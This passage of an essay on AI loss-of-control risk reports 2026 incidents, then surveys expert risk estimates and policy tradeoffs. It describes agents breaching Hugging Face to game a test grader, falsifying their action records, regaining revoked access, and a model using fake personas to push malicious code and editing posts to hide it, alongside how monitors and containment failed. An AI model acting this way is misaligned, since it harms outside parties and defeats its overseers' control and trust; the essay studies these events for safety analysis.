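Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alarm of 19 July, and OpenAI had several chances to act in that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Outsiders know about these failures mostly from OpenAI, because METR's investigators agreed not to assess how the company had handled the incident.

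OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though OpenAI had by then improved the monitors with this incident in mind. Staff also have to act on an alert, and when they received one on 27 June, they understood roughly what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

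None of the agents seems to have warned anyone. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. An automated search of some 1,300 records found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved. METR warns that this model made mistakes and may have judged the agents too leniently.

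This counts against Barak's hope of using models to monitor one another. OpenAI had started these agents separately and given them no means of talking to each other. Yet of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. But OpenAI had not asked any of them to monitor the rest. Its automatic reviewer, which did have that job, performed better, flagging most of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later showed it what the agents had done. Using AI to monitor AI may still work if the monitor has a separate task and no contact with the agents it watches.

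### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to cheat on a test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these accounted for 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

Many agents had already worked out the secret codes without solving the exercises. But they expected a grader to check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for clues about this grader at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes without the attack.

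This fits what Barak calls bounded misalignment, since even the worst conduct was connected to the task. Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But the case is also the best real example so far of instrumental goals. METR had AI tools sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. Of these, 97 seemed to want information about the grader or access to it, and 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected whatever access might be useful to the group. An exam question had led the agents to seek control of another company's servers, which is roughly what Tegmark and MIRI describe.

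The agents showed much less sign of self-preservation. They repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own exercise or crash their run, because the result might help the others. One concluded that its chances were already poor and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with the argument about instrumental goals, which predicts that a system will protect itself only where that serves its goal, because the group could pursue its goal without any particular member.

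The agents also tried much harder to deceive the imagined grader than to deceive people. METR found that many looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. But it found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to hide from humans. A system planning to take control would need to hide from humans above all, so the July agents' behavior provides little evidence of how well such a system could hide.

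### The UK institute's test

The second incident took place between 25 and 28 July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not have to escape confinement as OpenAI's agents had. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

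AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and then created fake people online to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages to strangers and attached harmful files to some of them. One agent posted public notes offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

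The maintainer refused the code. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system, and within about an hour they ended every run. The institute has found no harm, but it admits that several attempts came close and were stopped by people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It also admits that some exercises were faulty and led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Faulty exercises can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to succeed.

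Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations to examine whether the model had thought it was a game. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks rarer.

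So a belief that nobody was real doesn't explain the conduct well. The model seems to have adopted that belief when it suited the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. They conclude that evaluators should take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

Anthropic published its own findings the same day in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The institute and the company disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

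The answer matters for Tegmark's argument. If better training explains the change, developers found a serious fault in one generation of models and reduced it in the next, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test, researchers could learn little from the replays about how the models behave elsewhere, and MIRI's warning about systems that behave well under observation would apply. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need tests that the models can't recognise, or good records of how they behave in ordinary use.

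### Rogue AI or human error

The day after OpenAI's admission, Cameron (2026) wrote *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, which describes the event in the terms that Salvaggio objects to. Tegmark and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni later debated AI risks in a New York Post video. According to Etzioni (2026) in *Etzioni on AI*, they disagreed about whether the July breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error.

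People made many mistakes. OpenAI gave its agents impossible exercises, left its monitors off, ignored an alert, and restarted the tests before it understood what had gone wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit the safety of systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because it let the models connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the year's incidents had different causes, but in every case "they weren't being monitored".

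On the other hand, no person directed the attack. The agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An ordinary program given an impossible task reports an error or crashes, however careless its operators are.

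The attack probably depended on both human mistakes and the model's own tendencies. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the instructions and software that its customers use, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, so the company's choices mattered a great deal. But human error alone can't explain why models from two developers behaved so similarly after different mistakes. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic has described four more, in tests that a faulty set-up had connected to the internet.

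Martin's point still limits what one can conclude. The two July incidents happened in security tests with safeguards off, where the goal was to break into something. They show that current models can behave this way, but they don't show how often the models would do so when used as office assistants.

The cliff argument depends less than one might expect on whether human error or rogue AI explains the incidents. The human-error reading is reassuring only if people can stop making such errors. Tegmark thinks competition will keep developers in a hurry, and a loss of control that began with a careless engineer would be no easier to reverse. The rogue-AI reading is worse in one respect, because it implies good procedures may not be enough. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes its models find, but that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that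 a creative AI can do".

Tegmark and Etzioni agreed that companies can't regulate themselves effectively, and that an AI system should have no more access than its task requires. The access rule would probably have prevented the British incident, since no agent needed to write to strangers to attack a simulated network. It would have helped less at OpenAI, which had given its agents little access but didn't monitor them closely enough as they acquired more.

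### What the companies' staff fear

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. They are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

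The July breach supports Anthropic's point, because a model that OpenAI had kept internal did most of the damage. A company that stopped releasing models but kept testing and using them would protect the public from misuse without removing this danger. Outsiders would also have less chance to notice a problem.

The employees have seen how the models behave, which hardly anyone else has. Their fears are not measurements, though, and working on these systems every day may leave them too close to judge well. Still, their fears are harder to dismiss as the "free advertising" that Salvaggio complains of, since a company earns nothing from a product that its own staff think it can't release.

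### Why people regained control

OpenAI had lost control of its agents by the UN panel's broad definition, but not by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because regaining control was not extremely expensive. The company rebuilt part of its research systems, paused some training, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. People did regain control, so losing it need not be "game over".

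This counts against Tegmark's sentence if he meant it to cover every loss of control, but hardly at all against his argument, which is about much more capable systems. People who accept his argument might have put the chance of regaining control of agents like these at 98%, and people who reject it at 99.9%. With those numbers, someone evenly divided between the two views should go from 50% to only about 50.5% confident that the argument is wrong.

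Several conditions would make a loss of control hard to reverse. The July breach met almost none of them.

| What would make a loss last | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | What a real test would require |
|---|---|---|
| The system resists correction | Some agents simply waited when Hugging Face cut them off | A system that recognises a shutdown attempt and works against it |
| Its developer can't reach it | The models ran on OpenAI's own computers | Copies on machines that the developer can't switch off |
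| It plans better than people | Agents misunderstood the grading and disrupted each other's work | A system that is better at strategy than the people opposing it |
| People depend on it | Only a few researchers used the main model | An essential service that can't run without it |
| Nobody outside can help | Hugging Face and outside security experts were unaffected or quickly recovered | Simultaneous failures at most of the organisations that could help |

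Two details come closer to a lasting loss of control. OpenAI removed the agents' access in early July, but they regained it within days. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed, so the model had probably learned to look for such channels, and erasing the notes could not remove that habit. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. In both cases the clean-up was incomplete because people didn't yet understand the problem.

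Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, drew a gloomier lesson from the breach. He asked Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if one at this level had already escaped containment. Stronger models will probably find more ways to escape, but developers know more than they did in June. OpenAI has since required monitoring for tests of its strongest models and told staff to pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. If its next incident lasts an hour instead of weeks, that will be good evidence that developers can learn from failures, at least survivable ones.

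A test of whether loss of control is irreversible would have to meet most of the conditions in the table at once, with people trying as hard as they could to regain control. Success would seriously weaken Tegmark's claim, but after a failure people might be unable to use what they had learned. The evidence is also biased, because researchers can only study losses of control that somebody noticed and survived. A long list of recoveries would be encouraging, but it could never include the kind of case Tegmark fears most.

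Developers could learn more from drills in which they tell a model to stay in operation inside a physically sealed network that contains nothing of value, and a team tries to remove it. The most useful measurement would be how long the team takes, and whether that time grows with each generation of models. A model told to resist might behave differently from one that resisted for its own purposes, and a drill would reveal nothing about a system clever enough to lose deliberately. But a steady rise in removal time would give people a warning they could act on before anything escaped.

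A hospital or a bank can test its dependence on AI without using a dangerous model, by switching off its AI for a day and seeing what stops working.

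## How likely experts think loss of control is, and why they disagree

The 2026 incidents are poor evidence about how likely a lasting loss of control is, so any estimate of its probability has to rely on expert opinion. Tegmark relied on it in 2023, when he wrote in TIME that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. That figure is more than four years old, and the question behind it also covered outcomes other than extinction.

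### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

Tegmark's figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. Respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

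The median respondent gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 5% chance. A quarter gave it zero, but 48% gave it at least 10%, and they are Tegmark's "half of AI researchers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covers the next round of the survey, reports that only 559 people answered this question in the earlier round. Tegmark's half was therefore about 270 people, and each of them decided what else would count as extremely bad, so someone who feared a permanent dictatorship could have included it.

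AI Impacts asked smaller, randomly chosen groups more directly. It asked 149 people how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another 162 people estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control" advanced AI. Their median was 10%, meaning at least half of them answered 10% or more, which also fits Tegmark's "half".

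The second answer should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. AI Impacts suggested that it was higher either by chance or because people often make the mistake of judging a specific story likelier than a vague one. Grace and colleagues later asked 1,321 people the first question and 661 the second. They got the same medians as before, with averages of 16.2% and 19.4%. With groups this large, chance would produce such a gap in the averages less than one time in a hundred, so the wording is the likelier explanation for the higher answers to the second question, including a median twice as high.

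### What experts have said since

In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. The share who put the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes at 10% or more fell to 38%, from 48% in the previous survey, while the median estimate stayed at 5%. When asked directly about human extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording.

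The same researchers did not share Tegmark's priorities, so people can evidently give extinction a 5% or 10% chance without putting it first. More than half called alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, very important or among the most important problems in the field. But the researchers did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Asked about 11 worrying scenarios for the next 30 years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario.

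For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to compare 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

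Misalignment was not among the top five risks, but the experts still gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 9% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and concentrated power (23.5%).

These rankings favour Tegmark's critics, but they don't account for irreversibility, which is the core of his argument. The top score was "catastrophe", which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert who expected extinction would therefore have chosen the same score as one who expected a very expensive cyberattack. Loss of control also falls partly under "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes deception and self-copying by misaligned systems. The five-year period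 may also be too short to capture a danger that depends on superintelligence.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers) as well as superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work.

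In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all such catastrophic risk this century to AI. The panel gave a roughly 25% chance that, in that case, two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That second forecast supports people who worry most about concentrated power, though an authoritarian government might not be permanent.

Some individuals give much higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed a colleague who had resigned in protest at the AI companies' conduct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He has seen systems that outsiders have not, but people who were already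 worried are more likely to choose his job.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares his estimate with those of Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20%) and Elon Musk (up to 20%), and with Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could include many outcomes besides extinction. Estimates from prominent researchers range from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

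### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated risks to humanity for months. At the end, the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the AI experts put it at 12%, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported. The remaining gap gave the institute reason to doubt that the two sides disagree because they have not listened to each other.

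In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

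The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

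Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Ignorance does not explain much of it either. The sceptics in this study spent two working weeks on the subject and barely changed their views. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, which might suggest that they would worry more if they knew more. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys reports that researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

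Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while its absence would reassure the concerned group. Participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

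A crux can do so little because a person's possible future estimates must average out to their present one. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of good news. The good news would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

Bad news on a comparable question would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to only about 3.4%. The July 2026 breach was partly the kind of demonstration sceptics had asked for, since agents acquired access that nobody had given them. But the models stayed on OpenAI's own computers, so the breach would not have settled the question about copying and shutdown.

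The deeper disagreement was about the long run. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly every economically important mental task by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted, as Tegmark does in his rhino example, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

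The two groups are closer on Tegmark's claim about control than their estimates of 0.12% and 20% for existential catastrophe suggest. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion for a million years. Permanent AI control that kept eight billion people alive and comfortable would not count. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

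### Three outcomes that people confuse

These numbers refer to different outcomes, though people often quote them all as "the risk from AI". The figures in the table are medians, except for Saeri and colleagues' figures, which are averages, and Hubinger's, which is his own estimate.

| Source and year of estimate | Extinction | Loss of control | Other very bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 5%, including permanent disempowerment | 10%, counting only cases that end in extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% for "extremely bad" effects |
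| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 5%, including permanent disempowerment | 10%, with the same restriction | 5% for "extremely bad" effects |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% by 2100, including permanent collapse | No probability | Sceptics 30%, concerned 40% within 1,000 years |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Misalignment catastrophe by 2030: about 17%, or 9% with precautions |
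| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | No figure | No figure | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100: 2% to 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | No figure | No figure |

The column that matters most for Tegmark has only two figures, and both combine his first two propositions, because respondents had to judge both how likely people are to lose control and how likely that is to end in permanent disaster. Someone who answered 10% could think that loss of control is certain but people will recover nine times out of ten, or that it has a 10% chance of happening but is always permanent. The first person should want plans for recovery, while the second should want prevention above all.

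### What the numbers can support

Nobody has a track record at predicting human extinction, so we can only judge these experts by their forecasts on easier questions. They have done badly on those, mostly by underestimating AI. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought AI would take 27 years to have an even chance of solving the great open problems of mathematics, but Aaronson observes that it has already solved some.

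The institute's panel made a similar mistake this year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted in the spring that the best model's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The extrapolation that Naam cites had reached 26.7 hours by September. People who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its dangers. But the panel's estimate of catastrophe rises from 2% if progress is slow to 10% if it is rapid, so the 10% now deserves more weight than it did in June. Someone who considered the two cases equally likely would estimate 6%.

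Small changes in a question can shift risk estimates more than years of new evidence do. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after reading the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that a person who means 0.0001% is unlikely to write 5%. The reply is reasonable, but it does not rule out smaller distortions.

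Estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a million deaths or a $100 billion loss by 2030. The institute's experts gave AI as a whole between a 0.08% and 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by the same year, largely because they were estimating the chance of more than 800 million deaths.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people who chose to attend a discussion at Harvard nearly the same question that had produced a 5% median among AI researchers. The attendees' median was about 50% before the event began. Critics suspect milder self-selection in the large surveys, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea. AI Impacts' best defence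 is that its invitations did not mention risk and that people with little interest in the subject gave the same median, so a few worried enthusiasts can't have produced the 5%.

A single percentage also hides how little anyone knows. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates the problem with a die that has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you can't see. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and choosing a single number in that range would add no knowledge.

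The surveys show that experts as a group neither dismiss the danger nor agree on it. A government can't use them to determine whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%, so a sensible policy should be tested across that range.

### If the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.1%

By the earlier thresholds, which count only people now alive, $50 million of safety work has to lower the risk of extinction by at least 1.25 in a million to do as much good as spending the money on bed nets. A year's delay has to lower the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

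| Risk of extinction | Share of it that $50 million must remove | Share of it that a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | One part in 80,000 | 8% |
| 1% | One part in 8,000 | 80% |
| 0.1% | One part in 800 | More than all of it |

If the risk is 10%, safety work passes the test if spending $4 trillion at the same rate would remove the whole danger. At 1% the amount falls to $400 billion, and at 0.1% to $40 billion. Someone who thinks control is an ordinary engineering problem might believe that $40 billion would be enough, but someone who agrees with Aguirre that control is close to impossible could not. Bed nets also set a high standard, since few programmes against fraud or deepfakes would save as many lives per dollar, though they protect people from harms other than death.

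The case for spending much more on preventing loss of control is therefore strong at a 10% risk and still good at 1%. At 0.1%, it depends on finding unusually effective work. Some sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study would accept this. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

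The case for delay depends much more on the estimated risk. At 10%, a year's pause is justified if it brings even modest progress in safety research, but at 1% it would have to remove most of the risk. These thresholds generously assume that superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. If it would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay at 1% would have to remove 8% of the risk, which researchers might manage. At 0.1%, the delay would still have to remove 80%, so someone who accepts the sceptics' figure has little reason to support a long pause unless they also count future generations.

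## Whether the two priorities compete for attention, money and law

A government has to rank loss of control against present harms only where work on one takes resources from the other. People can fear both at once, but a parliament has limited time for bills and a ministry has a limited budget.

Many critics assume that the two priorities compete. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on how the public discusses extreme risks, cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A common argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from the harm AI is doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development of AI then made people worry more about extinction.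 It adds that more investment doesn't automatically make people care less about discrimination. The paper concedes that executives who fight regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but they could do that whichever danger they talked about.

### What frightening headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real headlines and opening lines in the style of the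 New York Times, to keep the quality of writing similar across groups. Participants then rated possible effects of AI.

The items about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people considered more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

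The one sign of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result was borderline statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if there were no real effects. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich, which employs both researchers.

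This is good evidence about readers, but they can rate both dangers highly, while a committee's time is limited. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, and every member rates both dangers nine out of ten. If four hearings go to loss of control, only six remain for everything else, even though the members are as concerned about fraud as before. The experiments also measured people's reactions to five short items on a single occasion, not the effect of years of news coverage on editors, ministers or foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the result as evidence against a simple theory of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

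Worry about one danger could also draw new attention to the other, and the committee might hold 20 hearings to cover both. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this is what normally happens. People who fear extinction may need public concern about present harms more than people focused on present harms need concern about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think campaigns built on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long.

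### Budgets and summits

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on budgets. In principle, programmes against present harms lose money only if spending on preventing loss of control exceeds the growth in total funding.

British spending shows why it is hard to tell whether the two priorities compete for money. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI (the most advanced models), for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This came on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The announcement doesn't break the new money down by purpose. Within a fixed £500 million, money spent on testing models can't be spent on protecting hospitals. But the total has grown a great deal while ministers have become more worried about control, and some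 of the testing serves both priorities. Officials can use a test of how well a model hacks to assess both the current threat from criminals and the risk of a future model escaping.

AI development itself is probably the larger competitor for money. Tegmark has guessed that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety. If that is roughly right, they could double it by moving about 1% of their other spending to safety, without shrinking any programme against deepfakes.

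Summits are a better place to look for crowding out, because a two-day meeting has a fixed length. Britain called the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit, and extinction was a prominent topic in the months before it. The agenda broadened in Seoul in 2024. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Space on the programme does seem to be scarce, but the topic that lost space was extinction, the reverse of what the *Nature* editorial warned of. Present harms did not necessarily gain that space, because governments also use these meetings to attract investment.

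Loss of control is moving up the agenda again. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda, citing how fast AI has advanced. That suggests events in AI shape the agenda at least as much as either camp's campaigning does.

### Whether Tegmark's measures would help present victims

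Tegmark's side mostly asks governments to restrict developers, which takes a lot of lawmakers' time but little public money. Whether this leaves them less time to address present harms depends partly on whether the same laws would reduce those harms too.

The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have done very little to reduce the harms AI already causes. It would have stopped the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months but left every existing model in use, including those that fraudsters and makers of deepfakes already had. It might have delayed newer harms, such as attacks by capable hacking agents. The letter also called for watermarks and for liability when AI causes harm. These measures would have helped victims more than the pause, and governments could have adopted them without it.

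Requiring proof of control before release is more promising. Tegmark explained this idea most fully in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the federal strategy, America's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the transcript. Tegmark complains that the United States has "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence" and wants something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. A developer would have to show independent experts, with numbers, that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. The standard would rise with the danger, so translation software would face almost no requirements and a system for designing DNA would face strict ones.

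How much expert review before release would help present victims depends on which harms the experts have to consider. If these included damage to mental health, a company would have to study its chatbot's effect on suicidal users before release instead of afterwards. But Tegmark would be "very happy" to start with a single light requirement, a quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government, and a chatbot that encouraged suicide would meet it.

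A rule about release also would not have covered the breach of Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI was still testing. To do so, it would have to apply to development too. Tegmark accepts the principle of restricting development, since he compares self-improving AI to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which scientists may do only in special laboratories and with permission.

Tool AI, Tegmark's alternative to AGI, would keep most of the benefits he hopes for. His examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save more than a million lives a year. Yet most present harms also come from tools. Voice-cloning programs used by fraudsters and hiring software that rejects people unfairly are both completely under human control. A limit on autonomy would make some cyberattacks more laborious, because attackers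 could no longer leave an agent to work unattended, but the other harms need separate rules about what people may do with tool AI.

The fourth measure is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's own polling found 64% in favour and 5% for the status quo. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If he meant the same poll, his figure includes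 the 31% who took neither side.

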